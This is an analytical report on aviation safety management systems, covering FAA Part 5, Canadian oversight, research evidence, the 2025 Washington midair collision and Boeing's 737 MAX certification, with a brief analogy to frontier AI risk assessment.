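The FAA estimated that the rule would cost airlines $224.3 million over ten years and that its benefits would be between $205.0 million and $472.3 million. The benefits depend on airlines fixing the problems they find, but the cost estimate excludes what they would spend on those fixes. At the low end of the range, the costs exceed the benefits even without that spending. The FAA judged that the benefits justified the costs, though Congress had left it little choice about issuing a rule.

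Small companies feared the rule would be a burden, and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents them within the federal government, proposed limiting it to incident management, strategic decision-making and reporting incidents to the FAA. The FAA refused because that would have left out most of what it considered necessary, but it added a requirement that an SMS suit the size, scope and complexity of the airline. At a large airline, each division might have a safety committee under a senior vice president, and the whole company might have another. At a very small one, the director of safety might do most of the work with a spreadsheet.

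Commenters also disagreed about what should count as a hazard. The University of Southern California's engineering school wanted to include finance, human resources and information technology. Most others who raised the issue wanted a narrower definition, and the FAA defined a hazard as a condition that "could foreseeably cause or contribute to an aircraft accident". In 2024 it extended the definition to cover incidents.

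Many airlines worried that journalists or lawyers would obtain their safety data. In 2012, Congress had barred the FAA from releasing data that companies submit voluntarily for an SMS, but this protection doesn't cover records that other regulations require, such as crew training records. Courts may also still order an airline to disclose its data in a lawsuit.

### What Part 5 requires

Part 5 has the same four components as Annex 19, which divides them into twelve elements. The numbering differs, but the sections correspond roughly as follows:

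| Component | ICAO's element | Sections of Part 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Management commitment | 5.21 |
| | Safety accountability and responsibilities | 5.23, 5.25 |
| | Appointment of key safety personnel | 5.25 |
| | Coordination of emergency response planning | 5.27 |
| | SMS documentation | 5.95, 5.97 |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification | 5.53 |
| | Safety risk assessment and mitigation | 5.55 |
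| Safety assurance | Safety performance measurement and monitoring | 5.71, 5.73 |
| | The management of change | 5.51, 5.71, 5.73 |
| | Continual improvement of the SMS | 5.75 |
| Safety promotion | Training and education | 5.91 |
| | Safety communication | 5.93 |

**Safety policy.** The accountable executive signs the policy, which must set out the company's safety objectives and commit the company to meeting them. It must specify how employees report hazards and what behaviour could lead to discipline. It also defines who answers for what, from the accountable executive through all managers to ordinary employees. If the company needs an emergency plan, the plan must assign authority and duties and fit with the plans of other organisations involved, such as airports.

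Two unions and two airline commenters wanted a guarantee that companies would not punish employees for what they reported. The FAA required the reporting system to be confidential and described it as a way to raise safety issues "without fear of reprisal". It declined to rule out all discipline, because some conduct, such as wilful disregard of procedures, may deserve it. The regulation did not explicitly protect against reprisal for reporting until 2024.

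Section 5.51 requires the company to apply **safety risk management** when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one, develops an operational procedure, or finds through monitoring a new hazard or a control that doesn't work. A "system" here can include people and procedures as well as equipment and software, provided they relate directly to air transport. A new route, aircraft type or contractor, or a change in flight-planning software, would trigger the process, but a change to the payroll system would not.

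The company must first analyse the system's purpose, operating environment and processes, and the people, equipment and facilities it needs. The FAA counts business pressures that limit what the airline can do as part of the environment. Some commenters wanted to drop this analysis and start with hazards, but the FAA kept it. The FAA's later guidance, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), explains that hazards often become evident while people are discussing how a system works.

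After identifying the hazards, the company analyses their risk, which Part 5 defines as a combination of predicted severity and likelihood. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and designs controls if it isn't. Before introducing a control, it must evaluate whether the risk will be acceptable with the control in place. Part 5 doesn't prescribe methods for these steps.

**Safety assurance.** The company must collect information about how its operations are really going. Part 5 lists the minimum:

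- monitoring of operations and of changes in their environment;
- audits of operational processes, and evaluations of the SMS itself;
- investigations of accidents, incidents and possible violations;
- a confidential system in which employees report hazards and suggest improvements.

Unlike ICAO, the FAA does not require airlines with large aircraft to analyse flight recorder data. Congress had told the agency to consider requiring it, but the FAA concluded that many older aircraft would need extensive modification, which many smaller airlines could not afford. An American airline can therefore comply with the FAA's rules while relying more on voluntary reports from its staff.

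The company must also assess its performance against its own safety objectives, and the accountable executive must review that performance. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, if a result is bad because staff are not using a control as intended, perhaps because they missed their training, the company should correct that. If staff are using the control as intended, its design is probably wrong, and the company must return to safety risk management.

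**Safety promotion.** Everyone with duties in the SMS, including the accountable executive, must receive training for them. The company must tell employees about hazards relevant to their work and explain why it has taken a safety measure or changed a procedure. An employee who reports a problem and never hears what happened may not report the next one.

Part 5 also requires a company to keep the results of a risk assessment for as long as the resulting control remains relevant, and the results of its monitoring for at least five years. An inspector can then compare what the company predicted with what it later observed.

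### An invented example: difficult landings at one airport

In an invented example, an airline's pilots file 12 reports of difficult landings at one airport over six months, out of 3,000 landings. The company-wide norm is 3 reports per 3,000 landings.

The safety department first checks whether this could be chance. If the airport's true rate matched the company norm and the reports were independent, only about 1 in 14,000 samples of this size would contain 12 or more reports. Even if the airline watches 100 airports, the probability of such a result at one or more of them would be below 1%.

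Reports of difficult landings might have risen only because one worried captain encouraged colleagues to file them. The department finds that the reports came from 11 crews, and flight recorder data show more late corrections close to the ground. The crews had followed the approach procedure correctly, so retraining them in it would not help. The airline opens a safety risk management process.

To analyse the system, a team of pilots, dispatchers and safety staff examines the runway, the approach procedure, the aircraft, crew training and local weather. The team finds that the airport has built a large hangar north of the runway. Ten of the 12 reports involved a northerly crosswind above 20 knots. The team identifies the hazard as turbulence from the hangar, which could push an aircraft off the runway just before touchdown.

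**Rating the risk.** The team uses the company's risk matrix. ICAO's manual offers one with five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and this airline has simplified it to four of each:

| Likelihood per landing | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: more than 1 in 10,000 | Medium | High | High | High |
| Occasional: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Low | Medium | High | High |
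| Remote: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 million | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable: less than 1 in 100 million | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The team rates leaving the runway as hazardous, meaning that serious injuries and major damage are likely. To estimate the likelihood, it has to guess how many difficult landings would end this way, and it settles on 1 in 1,000. Since 12 landings in 3,000 are difficult, the estimate for each landing is 12/3,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 250,000. This counts as "occasional", so the risk is high.

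The result depends heavily on that guess. If the team had chosen 1 in 10,000, the likelihood would be 1 in 2.5 million and the risk only medium. If it had also rated the outcome as catastrophic, because some aircraft that leave runways catch fire, the risk would be high again. The landing data are good, but the team can't use them to settle either the guess or the severity rating.

**Accepting or refusing the risk.** The airline's safety policy lets a fleet manager accept a low risk and the director of operations accept a medium one. Nobody may accept a high risk. The fleet manager wants to continue normal flights while the company studies the problem, but lacks the authority to decide this. The director of operations refuses the risk and stops landings there in strong northerly winds until a permanent control is ready.

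**Setting a control.** The team proposes a crosswind limit of 20 knots for the runway when the wind is from the north, and a simulator exercise for crews who fly there. The team must evaluate the proposal before the airline adopts it. If the limit prevents the ten landings in strong winds, about 2 in 3,000 landings will still be difficult. This lowers the estimated likelihood to 1 in 1.5 million, which is classed as "remote", and the risk to medium. The limit will also divert more flights to other airports, so the team increases the fuel they carry. The director of operations accepts the remaining risk in writing. Under the rules in force since 2024, the airline would also have to notify the airport.

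**Measuring the result.** The airline aims for no more than 3 reports in the next 3,000 landings but receives 4. If the control had made no difference, the chance of a split at least as favourable as 12 reports before and 4 after would be about 4%. The department also checks the recorder data, in case reports fell because pilots had grown tired of reporting.

Two of the four reports came from crews who landed in winds above the new limit because their briefing material still showed the old one. This is a failure to apply the control, so the airline corrects the material and keeps the limit unchanged. The other two reports match the forecast. The director of operations orders another review after 3,000 more landings.

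### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under Part 5, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, using a process it must define itself. According to the 2024 guidance, the people accountable for these decisions must be the operational managers or others responsible for the process involved. In the example, the safety department analyses the reports, but the director of operations accepts the remaining risk. If safety staff made the decision, managers could treat safety as another department's job.

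Several trade associations asked the FAA to define an acceptable level of safety. They feared that inspectors would otherwise apply their own standards, which would vary from one airline to another. The FAA replied that airlines should use the minimum standards in its existing regulations as the baseline. An airline can't use its risk matrix to justify breaking those regulations, but it has wide discretion above the minimum.

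As a result, two competent airlines may reach different conclusions about the same hazard. SKYbrary's *Risk Assessment Matrix* (2023) reproduces a sample matrix from the FAA's original guidance, with a red area for risks that are unacceptable and need further work. But no regulation requires airlines to draw the red area where the sample does. The FAA also lets its own branches use different methods for issues that affect only one branch.

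Inspectors can check much of the process without deciding whether they would have accepted the risk themselves. They can check whether the airline noticed the reports, analysed the system, rated the hazard, obtained a decision from an authorised manager, and measured the result. The FAA can demand information showing that the SMS meets Part 5. Proving that an estimate of 1 in 1,000 should have been 1 in 100 is much harder, unless the airline ignored its own evidence.

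The invented airline has thousands of similar landings and a company-wide norm for comparison, but a frontier AI developer has neither when it assesses a type of catastrophe that has never happened. The developer could fill in the same matrix, but its likelihood rating would rest almost entirely on judgment, and an outside inspector would have little evidence to challenge that rating.

The FAA said in 2015 that it would use its discretion in enforcing Part 5, because each SMS is different and compliance depends on the facts of the case. It encourages airlines to disclose and correct violations that their SMSs reveal. An airline that disagrees with the FAA's review of its SMS can appeal within the agency.

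Some trade associations suspected that the FAA would use SMSs to impose new requirements without the public consultation that the law requires. A control can become binding on the airline that designed it. If the crosswind limit in the example goes into the company's required operations manual, the airline must obey it, though other airlines that use the runway don't have to. If the FAA thinks a hazard requires the same measure at every airline, it must propose a rule and invite public comments.

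## Whether mandatory safety management has made flying safer

The FAA counted the past accidents that it judged an SMS could have mitigated, but it did so from old files, before the 2015 rule had any effect. Canada's experience is closer to a test, because Canada began requiring its airlines to have SMSs in 2005, and its auditors, accident investigators and Parliament have all examined the results. Researchers have also studied SMSs, mostly in factories and chemical plants. They have found some evidence that a good system reduces workplace injuries, but much less evidence about its effect on air crashes.

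### Canada's experience

Transport Canada, the country's aviation regulator, introduced the requirement in stages. According to a Canadian House of Commons committee, it applied to airlines whose aircraft carry 20 or more passengers and to the organisations that maintain those aircraft.

The Auditor General of Canada, who examines government departments on Parliament's behalf, audited the change twice. The first audit, *Oversight of Air Transportation Safety* (2008), warned that the department might be unable to recruit people with the right mix of skills for the new approach. The department also had no short- or medium-term indicators of what its civil aviation work achieved, so Canada had changed how it regulated airlines without first deciding how to measure the result.

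The second audit, in 2012, found that about 70% of aviation companies went without an inspection in 2010–11, although the department's own schedule called for one every year. Critics of SMSs find this figure the most useful. A member of Parliament read out the passage at a hearing, and the transcript is on openparliament.ca. The department had assessed risk indicators for the five largest airlines and their maintenance organisations, but seldom used them for about 70 other large companies and 4,000 small ones. Elsewhere in the hearings, MP Alain Giguère cited the Auditor General's finding that most inspection files did not show which records the inspectors had reviewed.

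Critics worried that inspectors were auditing safety paperwork instead of looking at aircraft and crews. The 70% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because only the large companies had to have an SMS, and they made up less than 2% of the total. Nearly all the companies that inspectors missed must therefore have been small. Assessing the large companies' systems may have taken time that inspectors would otherwise have spent on small companies, but a shortage of inspectors would have had the same effect.

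*Auditor General of Canada Identifies TCCA Safety Oversight Weaknesses* (Avionics News, 2012) reports that the Auditor General, Michael Ferguson, found the regulatory framework consistent with international standards and praised Canada's "excellent aviation safety track record", but wanted better surveillance of companies. According to openparliament.ca, Transport Canada told Parliament that it was replacing fixed inspection intervals with intervals based on risk. It had just introduced a tool for rating that risk, which it needed because the auditors had found the old indicators largely unused.

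A public-sector union took a less favorable view. PSAC-NCR's *Aviation safety* reports that inspections could now be as much as five years apart and that Transport Canada acknowledged being short of around 100 inspectors. The union has an interest in more government jobs, but the shortage would be a problem under any system of regulation.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), an accident investigator independent of the regulator, has criticised both the companies and Transport Canada. The TSB's *Watchlist fact sheet* (2012) says that Transport Canada did not always oversee companies effectively during the change. Safety management has been on the board's list of the most serious transport risks since 2010. The TSB's *Safety Management* (2026) adds that operators with a formal SMS are "not always able to demonstrate that it is working".

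Yet the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's (TSB) *TSB Recommendation A16-12* calls for formal safety management at every air operator, and draws on the case of one that had no SMS. Transport Canada had inspected this company often and in detail, but relied on it to plan its own corrections. The TSB (2026) found that this approach did not suit the company's capabilities. The inspections found problems but did not get them fixed, which counts against the idea that inspections could replace an SMS.

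An accident in 2007 suggests that the terms of the requirement matter too. A business jet touched down short of the runway at Fox Harbour, Nova Scotia. Wings' *Managing our safety risks* explains that airlines had to introduce their SMSs by fixed dates, but business operators could do so on their own terms and in their own time. The operator had no fully working SMS and had not properly assessed the risks of bringing this type of jet into its fleet. The TSB asked the operators' trade association to set deadlines.

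Witnesses before a later parliamentary committee disagreed sharply about SMSs, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The committee recommended that the government keep SMSs but back them with properly funded and staffed oversight.

### What researchers have measured

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), Australia's accident investigator, published a review of the research by Matthew Thomas, a consultant. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, searched seven databases for peer-reviewed studies in English since 1980 that measured some effect on safety in numbers. The search found 2,009 articles, of which 37 met the criteria:

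| Aim of the SMS | Studies with objective measures | Studies with self-reports only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing workplace injuries | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Preventing rare disasters | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 37 |

Airlines adopt SMSs mainly to prevent rare disasters, so the four studies in the middle of the table matter most here, but none was about aviation. The review's three aviation studies were a survey of aircraft maintenance workers in Australia, a survey of airline operations in Taiwan, and a study of employees' attitudes to unsafe acts.

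Two studies of workplace injuries, in manufacturing and the chemical industry, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified SMS. Most of the other studies with objective measures also found benefits, but they disagreed about which parts of an SMS produced them. Comparing certified companies with others cannot rule out that the certified ones were already more careful.

For rare disasters, the results were weaker:

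- A European study of major hazard sites (Hurst and colleagues, 1996) scored companies' safety management with a standard audit. The scores predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances.
- An American study (Elliott and colleagues, 2008) found only weak evidence that a company's record on everyday injuries predicted serious accidents.
- A study of British offshore oil and gas installations (Mearns and colleagues, 2003) linked lower accident rates to management commitment and to programmes that monitored and promoted workers' health.

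The American result fits poorly with the theory behind SMSs, which assumes that a company can learn about rare accidents from frequent small events. But a worker's fall from a ladder reveals little about the risk of an explosion. A hard landing is much more like the accidents an airline wants to prevent, so the theory may work better for carefully chosen events than for injuries in general.

Self-reports have a different weakness, which is that when the same manager rates both the company's SMS and its safety, enthusiasm can raise both scores and create a correlation. The review included only one randomised trial, in 15 manufacturing workplaces, and it measured changes in safety programmes but not in accidents.

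Thomas writes in the summary that SMSs appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but concedes in the discussion that even the latest research could not adequately answer the question. The second statement fits the four studies better. In *SMS Under the Microscope*, an article about the review for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Darby (2013) asked whether the industry had "oversold" the concept.

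Thomas did not recommend abandoning SMSs. He pointed out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and argued that some parts of an SMS rest on similar common sense. To prevent an event from recurring, for example, a company has to find out what caused it. But the effect of an SMS is harder to see than that of a parachute, which works within seconds, and the many activities in an SMS compete for staff time. Thomas warned that a growing list of required activities could draw effort away from the ones that matter most.

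The Australian Transport Safety Bureau has since begun another study, *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, because several of its investigations found significant problems in how companies used their SMSs. The study will document common deficiencies, which may help airlines improve their systems, but it is not designed to show whether having an SMS reduces airlines' accidents.

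### Why accident counts settle little

It might seem simpler to count crashes before and after the rule, but there are too few. Suppose that a country expects four fatal airline accidents in a decade, makes SMSs compulsory, and then has only two in the next decade. If accidents happen independently and the true rate has not changed, the number in a decade follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. The probability of two or fewer is:

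e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) = 0.0183 × 13 ≈ 0.24

In other words, about one decade in four would show an apparent halving, or better, if the rule had done nothing at all.

A real improvement can also go undetected. Suppose that SMSs halve the rate from four accidents per decade to two, and that a researcher will accept the improvement as real only if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. At the old rate, the probability of one accident or none in a decade is 9%, so only a decade with no accidents would pass the test. At the new rate, the probability of a decade with no accidents is about 14%, so the researcher would miss the improvement roughly six times out of seven.

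To have about an 80% chance of detecting it, the researcher would need a period in which the old rate predicted about 20 accidents. For this country that means 50 years, during which aircraft, training and air traffic control would also change. Combining several countries would supply more accidents but would also mix different rules, fleets and regulators.

American airline safety had improved greatly before SMSs became compulsory in March 2018. After the Colgan Air crash in February 2009, no American passenger airline had another crash on that scale until January 2025. The requirement to have a working SMS cannot explain the first nine of those sixteen years, which came before the deadline. Airlines' earlier voluntary systems may have helped, but so may better equipment and the new rules on pilots' training and fatigue.

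The 2025 crash is no better as statistical evidence that SMSs fail. But investigators can trace what an organisation knew before an accident and what it did about it, and here they did so in unusual detail.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet was approaching runway 33, which airliners use much less than the main runway. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River that the FAA had marked on its charts.

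The route passed under the approach to the runway. A helicopter at the maximum height of 200 feet over the east bank would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path. The route's design did not guarantee a safe distance, and controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. The helicopter crew had done this twice in the last two minutes.

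The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs control towers, had an SMS, and so did PSA Airlines, as Part 5 requires. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, lists the data that existed on encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| What the data recorded | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial airplanes and helicopters less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
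| Encounters from the row above at less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Airplanes within 500 feet of helicopters on Route 1 or Route 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of such close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |

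The 15,214 encounters are less alarming than they first appear, because they made up 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport and the radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping apart as agreed. The 85 closest encounters, an average of about two a month, are harder to excuse.

The air traffic service's national monitoring did not single out Washington, because it combined all the traffic at each airport and did not look at helicopters separately. One common indicator is how often equipment on airliners orders the pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The equipment does not give these orders close to the ground, so the indicator could not reflect the danger on the last part of the approach to runway 33, where the route and the flight path came closest. It was even reassuring, because the orders were less frequent near Washington (13.9 per 10,000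 flights) than in the country as a whole (21.7).

The service had better data but made little use of them. Staff used one radar system mainly to study efficiency, and nobody regularly counted the close encounters it recorded. Another system automatically flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. An SMS should identify arrangements that are dangerous even when everyone follows the rules.

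Tower controllers had noticed the hazard years before the DCA midair collision. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and it made further proposals in later years. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress that group members recalled no feedback from senior management on why it did not adopt the changes (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

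The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused because it used the term only for places on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of the routes, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews for Washington.

Controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable reporting problems. But a former quality control specialist, who waited until retirement to speak, recalled that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and described retaliation for raising safety issues. Controllers did file 90 mandatory reports, so the reporting system worked to some extent. In this case the service failed mainly in acting on them.

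PSA's SMS missed the risk for other reasons. The airline reviewed its pilots' reports and took part in a national data-sharing programme, but it had no access to the radar data on close encounters, and the shared data reached it three to six months late. It had identified trouble spots on the ground at the airport, but not the danger from helicopters. The hazard arose from the FAA's route, the Army's flying and several airlines' approaches, so even a well-run airline would have struggled to find it alone. In its latest amendment, ICAO addresses this weakness by telling companies to look for hazards where their work meets other organisations' work.

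The Army's case is the clearest example of compliance on paper. In November 2024, two months before the accident, an inspection rated the helicopter battalion's safety management 94% compliant. The inspection checked whether the unit had the required programmes, procedures and records. Yet its brigade had no programme for monitoring flight data, although Defense Department policy required one, and its pilots had not filed a single operational hazard report in the previous year. FAA radar data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site had exceeded the height limit at some point. The NTSB could not determine how the Army calculated the 94% score.

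In its online summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB lists the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, together with the agency's failure to review the data and act on recommendations. The contributing factors include the FAA's failure to follow and fully integrate its own SMS and the Army's failure to finish building one.

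The case is weaker evidence about licence conditions than about SMSs. The Air Traffic Organization is part of the FAA, and another branch of the same agency oversees it. Unlike an airline, it has no certificate that an outside regulator could suspend. A company that could lose its licence might have taken the controllers' proposals more seriously, though the Canadian experience suggests that this depends on how closely the regulator checks.

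### Defenders and critics

Defenders of SMSs argue that they reveal hazards earlier than accident investigations do. The Washington case partly supports this, since the controllers' warnings and the radar data both pointed to the right place. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, which is how the process should work. But the rejection of the controllers' proposals shows that an organisation with an SMS can still receive a correct warning and reject it.

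The second argument is that SMSs encourage staff to report problems. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that a confidential scheme run by NASA received more than 106,000 reports in 2023. But that scheme began in 1976, long before any airline had to have an SMS, so it mostly shows the value of confidential reporting. The number of reports is also a poor guide to how many led to a change.

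Defenders can also point out that accident investigators, who see these systems at their worst, keep recommending more of them. After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended an audit of the air traffic service's SMS, with published results, and an independent review of the service's safety culture. It asked the Army to set up a flight data programme and fund its SMS better. The FAA had already announced in December 2025 that it would combine its separate systems into one for the whole agency.

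The investigators' support for SMSs deserves weight, but their claim is hard to test. Kathleen Fox, then chair of Canada's TSB, told the parliamentary committee that SMSs can help any commercial operator "when properly implemented", as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. If people treat every accident at a company with an SMS as proof of poor implementation, no accident can ever count against the claim. To test it, a regulator would have to define good implementation in advance and then check whether the companies that achieve it are safer. The European study of hazardous sites did something similar, and its audit scores predicted nothing. However, the study used one audit method from the 1990s, and a better method might produce more predictive scores.

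Critics say that companies can comply on paper without changing how they work. The Army's 94% figure supports them, as does the TSB's complaint that some operators cannot show that their systems work. Boeing also had a voluntary SMS when a panel blew out of one of its 737 MAX aircraft in January 2024. A safety-culture expert told Canadian MPs that an SMS becomes effective only when the company has a mature safety culture, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Defenders reply that these cases call for better checks. This is reasonable, but it implies that having an SMS is weak evidence of safety.

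The other criticism is that regulators use SMSs as an excuse to inspect less. Canada did give up annual inspections, but the evidence suggests that a staff shortage was at least as much the reason as SMSs were. Regulators can't realistically check everything directly. The National Academies committee found that the FAA's safety branch may already be struggling to regulate the whole system, and that its staff need training to judge how companies manage safety. A regulator may be able to inspect differently when companies have SMSs, but it isn't clear that it can employ fewer or less skilled inspectors.

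The TSB proposes requiring companies to show that they are identifying hazards and putting effective controls in place. An inspector could ask an operator to name three hazards it found through its SMS in the past year, and to explain what it changed in response and whether the changes worked. The Army's brigade had no hazard reports from its pilots and no flight data to analyse, so it would have found those questions much harder than the checklist.

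## The 737 MAX crashes and the law of 2020

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, US law did not require aircraft manufacturers to have an SMS or an accountable executive. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. People inside Boeing had known about several of the weaknesses behind the crashes, so the case helps show what such requirements could have achieved. In December 2020, Congress ordered the FAA to require SMSs from manufacturers and tightened the rules on delegation and disclosure.

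### A function that relied on one sensor

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and sat in a different position, so the nose tended to rise too far in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

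MCAS responded to the angle at which the wing met the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this happened three times. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying to Jakarta struggled to keep the nose up after a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew regained control by cutting electric power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power.

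The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft began to give false readings just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157.

The airlines may have contributed to the crashes. Lion Air's mechanic gave investigators photographs, supposedly of the sensor repair, that turned out to show a different aircraft, and a whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of keeping unreliable maintenance records. But sensors fail and mechanics make mistakes, and neither should cause a large airliner to crash. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review before the MAX returned to service.

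### An assessment that Boeing did not repeat

Boeing originally intended MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a stronger version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, compared with 0.6 degrees before.

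After the crashes, the FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), shows that Boeing analysed failures of MCAS using Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

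Boeing's engineers considered high speed the critical case, so they concluded that the low-speed version needed no new assessment. They also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because they assumed the pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time.

Both conclusions depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or only about 1.1 degrees in that time. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had described the result as "catastrophic". In ten seconds, the stronger version of MCAS would move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees.

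The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The JATR found no studies to support it, and cited research in which private pilots took many seconds or even minutes to recognise a malfunction.

The panel also questioned a calculation. For an MCAS failure that Boeing rated as hazardous, the probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly. It put the second probability at 1 in 1,000, so the system could fail a thousand times as often and still meet the target:

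10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

In the panel's view, this was not a standard way of showing compliance, because the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests.

### What the FAA and the pilots did not know

Boeing had a strong financial reason to present the MAX as almost the same aircraft as its predecessor. Under a contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would owe the airline a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

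In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function. They wrote in their minutes that if they emphasised it as new, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

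Boeing also delivered about 200 aircraft knowing that an alert did not work on most of them. The alert should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which were less than 20% of the fleet. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it.

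The committee attributed these episodes to a "culture of concealment". The JATR described a less deliberate failure, in which Boeing spread the information about MCAS across many documents and gave it to separate groups within the FAA, so that no one at the agency could easily see what the function did. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes, and the conduct recorded in the 2013 minutes is hard to explain as disorganization. The low-speed redesign may have gone unreported for reasons other than deliberate concealment.

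### Delegated certification at Boeing

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the certification work. It had authorised the company to run a unit whose members reviewed designs and test results and decided, on the FAA's behalf, whether they met the rules. Boeing paid the unit's members, and many worked alongside the engineers whose designs they judged. The FAA chose which decisions to keep for itself on each project and was responsible for auditing the unit.

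Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, or about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. Some were new and had little certification experience.

The FAA first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and delegated more as the project went on. The agency initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated those too. The JATR members believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

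Boeing's procedures also made it difficult for unit members to consult the regulator. Members had to try to solve a problem within the unit first, and if they spoke to an FAA engineer about a technical question, they had to submit a summary of the conversation. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the members who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

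The committee documented four instances in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, a member agreed with the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. At least four members knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Some of this was within the rules, because Boeing was not required to submit the internal documents that recorded the test.

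The committee considered the delegation excessive. The JATR noted that most aviation authorities delegate such work, and that the amount delegated does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. The MCAS evidence fits the JATR's view better, because the FAA did not know enough about the function to decide sensibly which parts to delegate. More staff would have helped with that problem, but not with the committee's other complaint, that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other design questions.

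### Who was answerable

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the stronger MCAS. He had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom he formally supervised. In his words, "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." He told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

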